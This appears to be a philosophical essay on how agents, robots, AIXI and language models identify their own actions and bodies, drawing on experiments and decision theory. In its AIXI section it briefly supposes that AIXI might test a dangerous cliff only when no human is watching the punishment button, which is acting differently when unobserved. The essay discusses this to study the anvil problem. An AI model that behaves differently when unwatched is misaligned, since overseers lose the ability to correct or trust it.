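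Their robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. A fixed camera films it from about two metres in front, and sensors measure the angle of each joint and the direction the robot faces. From each camera frame, ready-made software extracts two silhouettes, one of the robot and one of either a person or another robot. The training data have no label showing which silhouette is the robot's own, and the robot has no description of its own shape.

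The robot learns from timing. One of the silhouettes in the current frame must fit the current joint readings, whereas a silhouette from another moment probably won't, because the robot will have moved. One neural network converts the joint readings into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. For each frame, the system blends the two silhouettes' lists, giving more weight to the one that better resembles the readings' list. Training makes the readings' list resemble the blend from the same frame more than the blends from other frames. Giving weight to the person's silhouette makes this harder, because a person's posture doesn't vary with the robot's joints, so training shifts the weight to the robot's silhouette. After training, the system picks the silhouette whose list best resembles that of the readings.

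Chen and colleagues tested this on frames they had kept out of training, where guessing would be right half the time. Their data consisted of 25,667 real frames for the robot-and-person case and 9,000 simulated frames for the two-robot case.

| Method | Robot and person | Two identical robots |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' system | 99.69% | 99.50% |
| The same with plain averaging in place of weights | 75.09% | 95.78% |
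| LLaVA v1.6 | 77.02% | 48.78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 62.91% | 59.44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 43.05% | 61.67% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.90% | 51.28% |

The last four are general models that process images and text. They received the picture and the joint angles but no training on the task, so their scores mainly show that matching joint angles to a body requires training. LLaVA did fairly well when the other body was a person but no better than chance when it was a second robot, perhaps because it relied on appearance. Appearance can't distinguish two identical robots, yet the trained system was almost always right.

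The system then used the silhouettes it had picked to train a second network, which predicts the space the robot's body occupies for any set of joint angles. This second stage depends heavily on the first, as Chen and colleagues showed by swapping the robot's silhouette for the other body's in some of the training frames. Their score was the area shared by the predicted and true silhouettes divided by the area covered by either, so a perfect prediction scores 1. With every training silhouette correct, the score was 0.902, and the silhouettes the system had picked did equally well. With 90% correct it was 0.867, with 70% it was 0.716 and with 60% it was 0.522. At the higher accuracies the network still predicted the robot's body but added a ghostly second one around the other figure. At 50%, where the silhouettes no longer indicate which body is which, the score fell to 0.107.

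These results support one half of the dilemma, because the robot could not learn what its body was like from silhouettes that did not single out its body. But they also undermine the other half, because the robot found its body without first having a model of it.

But the system did this using a sensory input from joint sensors, which report where the limbs are, whatever put them there. If a technician switched off the motors and posed the robot by hand, the readings would still fit its silhouette, and the system should still pick the right body even though the robot controlled nothing. The system finds the body whose joints it senses, whereas the control description is about the body that its commands move. These are normally the same body, but the difference seems to matter to people. When experimenters moved participants' fingers for them, they found it harder to recognise a hand on a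 screen as their own.

The robot's joint sensors do the same job as the elbow sensor that Anderson and Perlis gave JP-B4. Chen and colleagues add that such sensors are enough to find the robot's body in a camera image. Their task was in some respects easier than it would be in a real workplace. Every frame showed the robot and exactly one other body, so the system never had to detect that the robot was missing from the image. If two identical robots made the same movements at the same time, both silhouettes would fit the sensor readings.

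### Predictions, goals and the sense of agency

Psychologists have extended the comparator from motor control to the sense of agency, the experience of controlling one's own actions and, through them, events in the world. On this theory, I experience an event as my doing when it matches the prediction made from my command. If the theory is right, people already do something like what the reply describes. According to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership*, a review of the field, the comparator is well supported as a theory of motor control, but how far it explains the sense of agency is less clear.

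Tickling is the best-known evidence for it. A touch feels weaker and less ticklish when I produce it myself, as it should if my brain subtracts the sensation it predicts. In *The Forward Model*, Welniarz, Worbe and Gallea (2021) argue that the cerebellum could be the comparator, because it receives copies of motor commands as well as feedback from the body. But they limit the theory to a low-level feeling of control. They think that when somebody explicitly judges "I did that", other parts of the brain combine the comparator's result with context and beliefs.

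Leptourgos and Corlett (2020), in *Embodied Predictions, Agency, and Psychosis*, draw a similar distinction to make sense of conflicting findings about schizophrenia. Some patients feel that another agent controls their movements. In one study, these patients did not feel their own touch as weaker than someone else's, which is what we would expect if their comparator were faulty. Yet in other experiments such patients were more likely than healthy people to claim another person's hand on a screen as their own. Leptourgos and Corlett suggest that the feeling of agency depends on the efference copy, while the judgement of agency depends on weighing several possible causes, including oneself. To make that judgement, a person must already represent herself as a possible cause, and subtracting a prediction from a sensation does not give her that representation.

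Even the feeling of agency may not need a comparison. Christensen and Grünbaum (2018), in *Sense of agency for movements*, argue that a simpler model, based on the motor signal itself, explains the sense of agency for bodily movements equally well. If so, the sense that a movement is mine could come with the motor command, before any feedback arrives. This would fit the objector's view that an agent must grasp its actions as its own before it can look for their effects.

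*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues, 2025) tested the comparator against a different rival, the view that people feel in control when they get what they were aiming for. In each of two experiments, sixteen people tried to hit a target on a screen with one quick pen stroke on a tablet. They could see neither the cursor nor their own arms. The target turned green for a hit and red for a miss, except on some trials, when a hit turned it red or a near miss turned it green. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible they felt for the colour.

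When someone misses, her command should have led to a prediction of red. If the comparator theory is right, she should feel responsible for red and much less responsible for a green she didn't earn. If the goal theory is right, she should feel responsible for green whether she earned it or not. The ratings matched the goal theory. In the second experiment, the results for hits and the nearest misses were about 10^125 times more probable under the goal model than under the comparator model. The goal model also fit much better for misses of up to 120 pixels, which weakens the defence that the brain's predictions are too imprecise to register a near miss.

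The experiments have limits, most of which Schreiner and colleagues acknowledge. Green was the good outcome as well as the intended one, so participants may have been taking credit for success. Nobody checked whether they noticed their misses. The ratings were also explicit judgements, and even Welniarz and colleagues do not expect the comparator alone to explain those. The results therefore reveal little about whether the brain uses forward models to guide movement, or whether a machine could use one to find its body. They do suggest that feeling in control is a poor guide to what one controls. In earlier studies, people steered a dot while a computer blocked any key press that would have sent it the wrong way. They had less control over the dot than usual but felt they had more.

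Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius (2019), in *A match does not make a sense*, argue that even a comparator with perfect predictions would not by itself produce a sense of agency. They focus on babies and robots, because adults may have other abilities that turn a match into a sense of agency. For example, when experimenters tie a baby's leg to a mobile above the cot, the baby kicks more, and some researchers have taken this as a sign of a developing sense of agency. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue that a match shows only that a predicted and an observed sensation are alike. To feel "my action caused that", the baby must represent an action as its own, represent the event, and infer that the first caused the second. Premise 3 depends on the first of these requirements.

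The echo canceller in a speakerphone matches predicted sound to actual sound using an efference copy, a learned forward model and a comparator, but nobody would say that it has a sense of agency. It receives a copy of the signal that goes to the loudspeaker, learns how that sound will come back through the microphone, and subtracts its prediction, leaving mostly the voice of the person in the room.

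### What each system was given

An engineer connected the echo canceller to its own phone's loudspeaker. If she had connected it instead to the loudspeaker of a second phone on the same desk, it would have learned to remove that phone's sound just as easily, and nothing in the training would have revealed the mistake.

The same swap is possible with the other systems. In a two-player version of Freeway, a network trained on the other player's button presses would find the other player's chicken. Chen and colleagues paired simulated humanoid robots at random from two pools and made one of each pair the "self" by giving the system that robot's joint readings. Had they supplied the other robot's readings, the other robot would have been the self, and there is no reason to expect the accuracy to differ. The 99.50% therefore measures how well the system finds the body that goes with the readings,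 not whether it knows that the readings are its own.

In people and flies, the nerves that carry a command also supply the copy of it, and this wiring comes from growth and evolution rather than from an engineer. The goal theory also faces the circularity issue. The participants with the pen compared the target's colour with a goal, and they could learn something about themselves from the comparison only if the goal was their own.

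A defender of forward models can accept all this. Once an agent's forward model receives the agent's decisions as input, the agent can discover which of many bodies its commands move, and can discover this again if the body changes. It can do so without thinking about itself, which counts against premise 3. Premise 2 still holds in its modest sense, because in each of these systems something other than the learning process had already marked the right signal as the agent's output.

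## The reply from active experimentation

An agent that is unsure what it controls can learn from its ordinary behaviour, but it can also change its output on purpose and watch what changes with it. For example, someone in an unfamiliar hotel room can flip an unlabelled switch a few times and see a lamp go on and off. She doesn't need any idea beforehand of what the switch does.

Defenders of active experimentation deny premise 2, the claim that an agent must know which variable in its world model is its own action before it can find what depends on its actions. They answer that the agent only needs to act and then look for whatever moved. It can then discover both its own action variable and what that action affects, such as its body or a lamp.

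Like the reply from forward models, this one is a reconstruction. Research on curiosity-driven learning comes closest to it. *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces* considers cases in which nobody knows beforehand what an agent can do, such as a robot surrounded by objects, only some of which it can grasp. It suggests that children are in a similar position, since they don't know how much they can do or will learn to do.

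### A cue that both lights follow

In the earlier example, the agent controlled one of two lights, L, without knowing which. A record of its own bits was enough to identify the light it controlled, because the other light, R, followed an independent coin. A modified version adds a cue, a signal on the wall that shows 0 or 1 at random at each step. The agent habitually sends whatever the cue shows. L still copies the agent's bit at the next step, but R now copies the cue. The agent knows that one light copies its output and the other copies the cue, but not which is which.

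As long as the agent keeps to its habit, its bit always equals the cue, so both lights match its output every time. "I control L" and "I control R" each predict this with probability 1, so both hypotheses still have probability one half after a thousand steps. Taking the cue into account helped with the flashing arrow because the player sometimes disobeyed it, but it doesn't help here because the agent always follows its cue.

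Suppose the agent now ignores the cue for *k* steps and chooses each bit by tossing a private coin, meaning one that affects nothing in the room except through the agent's output. L still matches every bit. R matches only when the coin happens to agree with the cue, which has probability 1/2 at each step. So

P("I control R" survives *k* steps) = (1/2)^*k*.

After seven steps the false hypothesis has a chance of 1/128 of surviving. More data of the old kind would never have refuted it.

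An agent that suspects the cue can find out even faster by sending the opposite of what the cue shows. L will then show the agent's bit and R will show the cue, so one step is enough to tell which of the two the agent controls. Using the coin takes longer, but it also works when the agent has never noticed the common cause.

Many learning programs experiment only occasionally. They usually take the action that currently looks best, but with a small probability ε they choose at random instead. If the agent follows its habit but tosses the coin on a fraction ε of steps, the false hypothesis survives *n* steps with probability (1 − ε/2)^*n*. With ε = 0.1, it has a 60% chance of surviving ten steps, and it takes about 135 steps for that chance to fall below one in a thousand, compared with ten steps for an agent that tosses the coin every time.

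### Finding oneself in a game

In *Self-orienting in human and machine learning* (2023), De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues tested people and programs on "self-finding" tasks built from simple video games. The group includes L. A. Paul, whose "avatar problem" is the same puzzle. To play well, players had to work out which of several candidates they were. The 124 human players were close to optimal. Well-known deep reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error which actions bring reward, were far from optimal, although they do very well at much more complex games.

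Algorithms of this kind normally try actions at random, so a lack of variation is unlikely to explain the result. A more likely explanation is that an algorithm can learn which button tends to bring a reward on which screen without working out which figure is its own. When it then controls a different figure, much of what it learned no longer applies. *Learning to Play Video Games with Intuitive Physics Priors* (2024) describes a later method whose first step is to find the controlled figure.

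Newer systems can do this without a special step. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models that reason in writing before they answer, using simple grid games that 32 people had learned in a brain scanner. The models saw each object only as a colour with a position. In one run, DeepSeek V3.2 received the allowed actions and an answer format, but no description of the game. It wrote 12,115 characters of reasoning before its first move, much of it about which object the model might be. It considered GREEN and DARKBLUE and worked out what moves each could make. Then it chose "up", saw DARKBLUE go from (6, 9) to (6, 8), and concluded that DARKBLUE was its character.

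One matching move is weak evidence, since DARKBLUE might have drifted upward on its own. But the model tested its conclusion again with each later move, and it went on to win the level. The type of program matters a lot in this game, called Zelda. Among the levels each player solved, the median number of steps to a first win was 62 for people, 49 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 23,940 for a deep reinforcement learning program. These figures measure how fast a player learns the whole game, and DeepSeek's comes from runs with general hints about grid games, so they don't isolate how fast a player works out which object it controls. The written reasoning seems to matter too, since the share of levels that DeepSeek V3.2 solved across all the games fell from 65% to 18% when Botos and colleagues switched it off.

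*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that also consists of games without instructions or a stated objective. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played 25 of these games and compared them with language models. Both groups often tested hypotheses, but people more often explored without a definite one. People later corrected 11 of the 15 false conclusions they voiced about how a game worked, and language models that completed their games corrected 451 of 593. Liu and colleagues add that language models with well-designed supporting software now score near the maximum on the public games. The gap that De Freitas and colleagues found therefore applies to certain learning algorithms rather than to machines in general.

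None of these players had to discover which signals were its own actions. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), an agent in ARC-AGI-3 is given a list of available actions but not told what they affect. DeepSeek V3.2 had a similar list, and the conversation format separated its past moves from the game's replies. It also wrote "Possibly we are the agent?" before making any move, so it can't have learned to use "we" from its experiment.

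### Robots that time their own movements

Roboticists used experiments of this kind to let machines identify their own bodies long before language models played games. *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures* (Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner, 2019) describes a humanoid robot, built by Michel and others, that made random arm movements in view of its own camera. The robot learned the usual delay between sending a command and seeing motion. It could then identify its own body parts as the things that moved after that delay.

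Timing is good evidence because an unrelated movement is unlikely to start at the right moment after several commands. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a robot's arm starts to move between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after each command, and that a passer-by starts to move about once every ten seconds, at unrelated times. The chance that the passer-by starts within the 0.2-second window after a given command is about 0.2/10 = 0.02. The chance of this happening after each of three separate commands is about 0.02^3, or eight in a million.

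The robot's irregular timing matters because it serves the same purpose as the private coin. If the robot moved on a steady beat, a sign flashing at the same rate could fit its commands as well as its arm did, for the same reason that R fitted the agent's habit.

*Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes two related methods. Fitzpatrick and Metta looked for correlations between motor signals and motion in the camera image. Gold and Scassellati's robot used dynamic Bayesian models, which assign probabilities to sequences of events, to compare how likely the observed motion was under each possible cause. The agent reasoned the same way about its two lights.

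These robots come closer to the control description than the humanoid that Chen and colleagues trained on joint readings. A robot that looks for movements following its commands would not classify an arm as part of itself if somebody else was moving it.

But the robots' designers had built in much of the result. *Robot in the mirror* calls self-recognition in most such work "largely engineered". *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) calls an early robot that learned its own delay a rather incomplete model of the self-awareness found in infants. The robots also had a record of when they sent commands, and the method doesn't explain why a robot should treat that record as its own.

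### Babies who kick a mobile

A baby who kicks more when one leg is tied to a mobile seems to be experimenting. *A computational model of infant sensorimotor exploration in the mobile paradigm* (2025) groups the mobile studies with others in which a baby's head movements, facial expressions or sounds can produce an effect. It says that infants presumably first learn to distinguish their bodies from their surroundings by detecting the effects of their own actions. If so, babies do what the reply describes.

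The extra kicking has a simpler explanation, though. Suppose the baby's nervous system follows one rule: whichever limb moved just before something interesting happened becomes a little more likely to move again. The tied leg will then kick more than the other leg, and will slow down once kicking no longer does anything interesting. The rule contains no hypothesis about causes and no representation of the baby. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues require that a baby with a sense of agency represent the kick as its own action and as the cause of what it sees, and a baby that only followed this rule would do neither.

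It is hard to tell from kicking alone whether a baby is experimenting. Liu and colleagues note the same problem with adults. Somebody who keeps pushing an object in a game may be testing an idea, carrying out a solution or persisting in a mistake. The researchers asked their players to think aloud for this reason, but a baby cannot do that. A baby who kicked, paused to watch and then tried the other leg would be better evidence of an experiment, but a slightly more elaborate rule could produce that behaviour too.

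A study of newborns shows that a nervous system can distinguish its own body's touch from someone else's without any search. Babies turn their heads by reflex when something touches their cheek. Georgie and colleagues report that newborns did so almost three times more often when the touch came from outside than when they touched themselves. Touching your own cheek produces sensations in both the hand and the cheek, whereas somebody else's finger produces one only in the cheek. A reflex can respond to that difference without the baby thinking about whose hand it is.

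### Acting before knowing what one acts on

The objector can say that all these experiments begin too late, because an agent can vary "my output" only if it already has an output and can send it. *Individual and Collective Autonomous Development* (2021) makes this starting point explicit by giving its agent a set of actions and a set of variables it can observe, including its own internal ones. The agent learns how the actions affect the variables and where other things in the environment limit what it can do. It can discover its capabilities by inspecting its own program, but only because the program already contains them.

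The defender can accept this, because being able to send a signal is an ability and premise 2 demands knowledge. People have the ability very early. According to Nguyen, Georgie and colleagues (2020), in *Sensorimotor representation learning for an "active self" in robots*, foetuses startle from seven or eight weeks, and these first movements seem to be spontaneous, not responses to sensation. Once their sense receptors develop, the movements inevitably produce sensations, so a foetus can begin to link the two. It would be strange to say that an eight-week-old foetus knows which variable in a world model is its own action. (Some philosophers explain self-reference itself through abilities like this one.)

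For a clearer test, suppose both warehouse robots are on flat ground with nothing in the way. The program sends "forward" at random moments, without knowing whether this will change the conveyor switch, R1's drive command or R2's. Each time, R1's drive voltage rises and the other two don't change. The program has now found its own action variable by acting before it knew which one it was. Causal discovery researchers would call this an intervention with an unknown target. Premise 2 is false if it means that an agent must know in advance which variable in its world model it sets.

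But the program used a record of when it had sent "forward", as well as its ability to send the command. It compared three voltages with those times. Without the record, it would have detected one voltage rising now and then but had no basis for connecting this with its own decisions.

Sometimes background knowledge can replace the record. The agent with the cue can identify its light even if it forgets every bit it sends, because it knows that one light copies the cue and the other copies its output. Once L differs from the cue, L must be the light it controls. But this inference relies on knowing that the light that differs from the cue is following *its* output. An experiment therefore needs both an ability and something that connects the change to the agent, either a record of what it did or knowledge of how its output appears.

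In *HITCH* (2026), which describes a model that operates a humanoid robot from pictures and language, the designers supply this connection. For each item of the body's state, the model receives the value it commanded and the value the sensors measured. From the difference, it can detect that an object blocked its hand or that a crouch did not go far enough. The designers marked which value is the command, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

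An agent that experiments can also notice when an engineer has given it another machine's log, which the systems trained on recorded data could not. It can choose ten random bits, send them, and compare the log with its plan. If the log came from another machine that sent its own independent random bits, it would match the plan with probability (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the agent would almost certainly notice the swap.

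The objector will answer that the output label is now on the plan instead of on the log. That is true, and a technician who also replaced the agent's memory of its plan would defeat the check. But the agent has only one plan, which it sends and remembers, so it doesn't have to work out which plan is its own. All that remains of premise 2 is the claim that the agent must be built so that its decisions reach an output channel and, usually, leave a trace it can use. Premise 3 requires the agent to think of those decisions as its own, but the warehouse program found its voltage without doing that.

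### When the experiment fails

A private coin helps a robot identify itself only if other robots' coins don't give the same results. Computer programs usually generate their random choices from a starting number called a seed, and researchers often fix the seed so that they can repeat a run. (Botos and colleagues list failing to set the seed among the bugs in an earlier version of their reinforcement learning program.) Two robots with the same code, the same experiences and the same seed would toss identical coins. If each robot controlled one of the two lights, both lights would match both robots' bits, and "I control R" would survive with probability 1 however long the experiment lasted. People who looked for themselves on a shared projection tried to move differently from their neighbours, which would also fail if the neighbours made the same choices.

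An agent acting at random also learns nothing about actions it never tries. Another bug on the same list limited random exploration to two actions in games that had six, so the program could not learn what the other four did by exploring. Random action also can't single out a player's own figure if she controls something else too. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, a grey clone replays the player's successful moves, so her choices affect both the clone and her own figure.

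Delay is less serious than it looks, at least for an agent with a good memory. Suppose L copies the agent's bit after some fixed number of steps, and the agent knows only that this number is between 1 and 50. It now has 100 hypotheses, one for each light and each delay, of which 99 are false. If it tosses a private coin at every step, each false hypothesis survives *k* comparisons with probability (1/2)^*k*, so the expected number of survivors is

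99 × (1/2)^*k*.

If the agent doesn't know the delay, this number is 99 times as large, and about seven more tosses make up for that. The agent must also keep its record for up to 50 steps while it waits.

Brains seem to tolerate delay less well than the calculating agent does. In an experiment that Georgie and colleagues describe, people moved one robot arm with their left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a touch on their right hand. The longer the delay between movement and touch, the more the touch tickled, as though somebody else were producing it. A delay that varied from trial to trial would be harder for the calculating agent too, because it could no longer match each bit to one later state of the light.

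The remaining difficulty is that trying actions can have bad consequences. ARC-AGI-3 gives less credit to players who use more actions than people needed, so each test reduces the score unless it also makes progress. A physical robot may be unable to undo the effects of a test. *HITCH* gives the example of knocking an object off a table.

The warehouse program started in the worst case, with R1 on the edge of a ramp. Sending "forward" would show which robot the program drives, but if that robot was R1, the test would send it down the ramp. A careful program would try something harmless first, such as flashing a headlamp. If R1's headlamp flashes, the program can hold back the drive command, provided it knows that its headlamp and wheel signals go to the same robot.

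## The reply from a built-in interface, as in AIXI

A chess program doesn't have to infer which moves are its own, because its programmers have connected its search procedure to one side of the board. Whatever move the procedure returns becomes that side's next move. If the program had to infer which moves were its own from a record of the game, the circularity objection would apply to it. Defenders of a built-in interface say that agents in general are like the chess program. The designer fixes which symbols are the agent's actions, so the agent doesn't have to identify them and the circularity doesn't arise.

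All the robots, networks and game players described so far had an output label before they learned anything. An objector can argue that the other replies fail to explain this label. On this reply, the label needs no explanation, because an option is just something the agent's decision procedure can send. According to Premise 2, the agent must know which variable in its world model is its own action. The defender answers that the action was never one of the modelled variables, because the agent chooses it and models only what comes back.

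This reply is plainly right for some agents. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, accept that a sharp division between agent and environment is accurate for an algorithm that plays chess, Go or a video game. Alexei, the player Demski and Garrabrant imagine, is in the same situation. The dispute is about agents that are part of the world they act on.

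### AIXI's rule

The most exact version of the reply is AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent. At each step t, AIXI sends an action aₜ and receives a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₜ. It tries to collect as much reward as possible by some final step m. In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, slightly simplified, AIXI chooses

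aₜ = arg max[aₜ] Σ[eₜ] max[aₜ₊₁] Σ[eₜ₊₁] … max[aₘ] Σ[eₘ] (rₜ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

"arg max[aₜ]" picks the action that maximizes everything to its right. Σ[eₜ] adds up the results over every percept that could follow. For each of those percepts, max[aₜ₊₁] picks the best next action, and the sums and maximizations alternate until step m. The last factor, ξ, is the weight AIXI gives to receiving the percepts e₁…eₘ if it sends the actions a₁…aₘ. The double bar separates the percepts, which AIXI predicts, from the actions, which it supplies.

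In one version of the definition, ξ is itself a sum:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p for which U(p, a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ

U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program p is a candidate environment that takes AIXI's actions as input and returns percepts. ℓ(p) is the program's length in bits, and each extra bit halves its weight, so simpler environments count for more. Before returning each step's percept, a program may read only the actions up to that step. No real computer can carry out the whole calculation, because it covers infinitely many programs and no general method can determine which of them will ever return an answer.

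The warehouse shows how the rule works. R1 is on the edge of the ramp, R2 faces an empty aisle, and AIXI has two steps left. Suppose that only two programs, p₁ and p₂, fit everything it has seen so far, and that they are equally long. Both simulate the entire warehouse, but p₁ passes the action to R1, whereas p₂ passes it to R2. AIXI can drive forward, flash a headlamp or wait. Driving R1 off the ramp brings a reward of −10 and ends the matter, driving R2 forward collects a parcel worth 1, and everything else brings 0. With the two programs' weights scaled to one half each, the values are:

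- Driving forward at once: ½ × (−10) + ½ × 1 = −4.5.
- Flashing, then doing whatever is best: ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If R1's headlamp lights up, AIXI waits, and if R2's does, it drives.
- Waiting, then doing whatever is best: 0. Waiting reveals nothing, so AIXI would still not risk driving.

AIXI therefore flashes the headlamp. If R1's headlamp lights up, p₂ has returned the wrong percept and drops out of the sum. AIXI learns what it needs to know about the two robots without searching a list of voltages for its own action.

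### An argument rather than a variable

p₁ must contain a line that sets R1's drive voltage according to the incoming symbol. AIXI's rule supplies p₁ with an action and uses the percepts that p₁ outputs, without examining that line. In programming terms, the action is an argument, a value supplied to a function from outside.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) points out that control theory and reinforcement learning also keep the agent out of the probabilistic model and treat its actions as indexes. Choosing an action selects one probability distribution from a family, much as choosing a date selects one line of a tide table. Looking up Tuesday's line is no evidence that the table is accurate. Similarly, AIXI's choice to flash the headlamp leaves p₁ and p₂ equally likely, and only the light that follows can be evidence for one over the other.

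The output label is in AIXI's decision rule as well as in the programs. AIXI maximises over the symbols it sends and sums over the symbols it receives. If the two were swapped, the rule would pick the most rewarding percept, as if the agent could choose what it observes, and average over what the agent might do. The rule therefore makes sense only after someone has decided which symbols are actions.

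An objector can say that this decision is what needed explaining. The defender can answer that every explanation of an agent has to start from some wiring, as it did for JP-B4's elbow sensor, and that it is unreasonable to require an agent to discover its own wiring before it can do anything. This answer meets the objection as an account of how an agent can get started.

### The wire is also in the world

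The objector's better argument is that AIXI's output channel would be a physical object. Suppose AIXI runs on a server in the warehouse and sends its actions out through a cable. A complete model of the warehouse includes the server and the cable, and in that model the voltage on the cable has ordinary causes, such as the state of the server's circuits. The same event then appears twice, as a symbol that AIXI supplies from outside and as a voltage inside the simulated world, and nothing in AIXI's rule connects the two.

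A bridge hypothesis is a rule linking an agent's model of the world to what it perceives, which the agent treats as uncertain and revises in light of evidence. Rob Bensinger's *Building Phenomenological Bridges* explains the idea with an imaginary agent called Cai. At each moment, Cai sees four patches of colour, each cyan, magenta or yellow. It models its world as a grid of nine tiles, each black, white or grey, with itself as the black tile in the middle. To test this model against what it sees, Cai needs a rule that links tiles to colours, such as "black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta".

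The choice of bridge affects the rest of the model. Cai could instead suppose that a grey tile to its north looks cyan, as a black one would. This makes the bridge more complicated but allows much simpler laws for how the tiles change. Both versions fit every colour Cai has seen but predict different future colours. An agent must therefore count the complexity of both its bridges and its physics. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* warns that, without penalising complicated bridges, an agent could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot.

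Cai's rule links the world to the agent's input, but a bridge can also link a decision to its physical consequence. For the warehouse, one output-side bridge would be "when I send the symbol *forward*, the voltage on R1's drive wire rises", and another would name R2's wire. The designer has already fixed the symbol, but the agent has to learn which event in its modelled world corresponds to it. It can do this by experiment, as the warehouse program did.

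The designer could instead write the link into the agent as an axiom that no evidence can change. That works until a technician swaps the two robots' radio receivers. The agent would then keep calculating the consequences for R1 while driving R2. An agent with an uncertain bridge could notice the swap and correct itself. AIXI can cope too. If the swap happens at midnight, some programs pass its actions to R1 until then and to R2 afterwards. But in AIXI the link is part of each program's code and isn't stated as a separate hypothesis.

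### The anvil

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that an agent without such a link will misjudge threats to its own hardware. The essay is a dialogue with Xia, a fictional defender of AIXI. Suppose AIXI controls a robot arm that could drop an anvil on the computer running AIXI. Its candidate programs take an action and return a percept, so it will normally expect more percepts after the anvil falls. It may expect to go on seeing the laboratory where it has spent its life, or even to see more clearly if it has noticed grit on its camera lens.

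Xia suggests giving AIXI a sensor that scans its transistors and reports their states. Bensinger answers that AIXI would learn to predict the sensor's readings but would still plan as though its later actions came from an undamaged memory. This is because AIXI's decision rule maximizes over actions at every later step, so it calculates as if it would still choose the best available action after any damage.

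Xia also suggests punishing AIXI as it approaches a danger, such as the edge of a cliff. But AIXI might notice that punishments come only when a human hand is near the button, and then test the cliff when nobody is watching. Bensinger argues that adding a special symbol for death to the percepts doesn't help much either, because a program that returns all the percepts so far and then "death" forever is longer than some program that carries on without it. If the extra instruction takes, say, 20 bits, the program that predicts death starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one. The two make the same predictions about everything AIXI can survive, so safe experience won't change that ratio.

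Readers disputed this in the discussion under Bensinger's essay. Cyan expected the program that predicts an end to percepts to be shorter, because a program in which percepts continue after the computer is smashed needs extra code to treat one lump of matter as an exception to physics. itaibn0 replied that every program to which AIXI gives significant weight must already treat that lump as special, because the lump has to correlate with AIXI's percepts and actions. This special treatment is the hidden bridge again. How much code the exception needs depends on how the program handles its input, and neither commenter calculated it.

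The commenter dankane described how AIXI might discover its own hardware. AIXI finds a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match its own. It makes a trivial change to BRAIN, sees that its actions now have different effects, and concludes that it can act on the world only through BRAIN. Bensinger thought this reasonable but said that AIXI would still treat BRAIN as a tool, like a shovel. In reply, dankane said that AIXI would have good reason to look after a tool it could do nothing without.

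That answer narrows the problem considerably. Some of AIXI's programs ignore all input and return no more reward once BRAIN is destroyed, and an AIXI that gave them enough weight would keep anvils away from BRAIN. So AIXI can represent the loss of its influence on the world, but it can't represent that the choosing itself would stop or go wrong. In terms close to Perry's, Bensinger says that AIXI can entertain "every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis".

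Cole Wyeth reported in the same discussion that Hutter, his co-author on the 2025 paper, doubts that the anvil problem matters in practice, because an agent that can watch its own hand write with a pen can gradually learn what its hardware is like. The possible exception is the component that generates and holds its action bits, which is the part an output-side bridge would have to reach. Nobody can run AIXI to settle the question, and a computable approximation that avoided anvils might do so only because its trainers had taught it to.

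### When a model takes its own output for evidence

Trying to avoid the problem by removing the special slot and letting the agent predict its actions along with everything else can go wrong, as Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind show for sequence models. These models, which include language models, learn to predict the next item in a series. Such a model can act by predicting what an expert would do next and then doing it.

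In their example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks box 1 with probability ½. But in all its records, whoever opened box 1 found the prize there. If the model treats its own choice like any other item in the series, it concludes

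P(prize in box 1 | A = 1) = 1,

and it would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The model's choice has no such cause, so the model should treat it as an intervention:

P(prize in box 1 | do(A = 1)) = ½.

The delusion can also reinforce itself. Suppose the expert is right only nine times in ten, and the model has to name a box several times before anyone opens one. Each time the model names box 1, the odds it assigns to box 1 rise by a factor of nine. After three times, the odds are 729 to 1, based only on its own guesses.

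Correcting the delusion requires two kinds of information. One is the causal structure, since a choice that determined where the prize went really would be evidence about its location. The other is which items in the series the model produced itself. In a written conversation, the model's words and the user's words are the same kind of symbol, so distinguishing them takes additional information. Ortega and colleagues compare this information to the efference copy. They add that the delusion does less harm when observations are rich enough to reveal the task, because treating its own choices as evidence then has little effect on the model's conclusions.

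A heading such as "action" would not be enough to prevent the mistake, because that column contains the expert's choices in the training records and the model's choices later. An output label has to show both that a symbol is an action and whose action it is.

### Putting the agent inside its model

Everitt and colleagues keep AIXI's alternation of actions and percepts but place the agent inside the environment. The environment has a hidden state, which contains facts about the agent that the agent doesn't know, and both the agent's percepts and its actions can depend on that state. The model therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's own actions, and an action can be evidence about the hidden state as well as change what comes next. In one of their examples, looking at pictures of cats may be a way to procrastinate and also a sign that the air in the room is bad.

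They develop the point with a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Suppose, with made-up figures, that half of all agents have the parasite, and that 80% of those with it and 20% of those without it would pet a kitten. Then

P(parasite | pet) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, but P(parasite | do(pet)) = 0.5.

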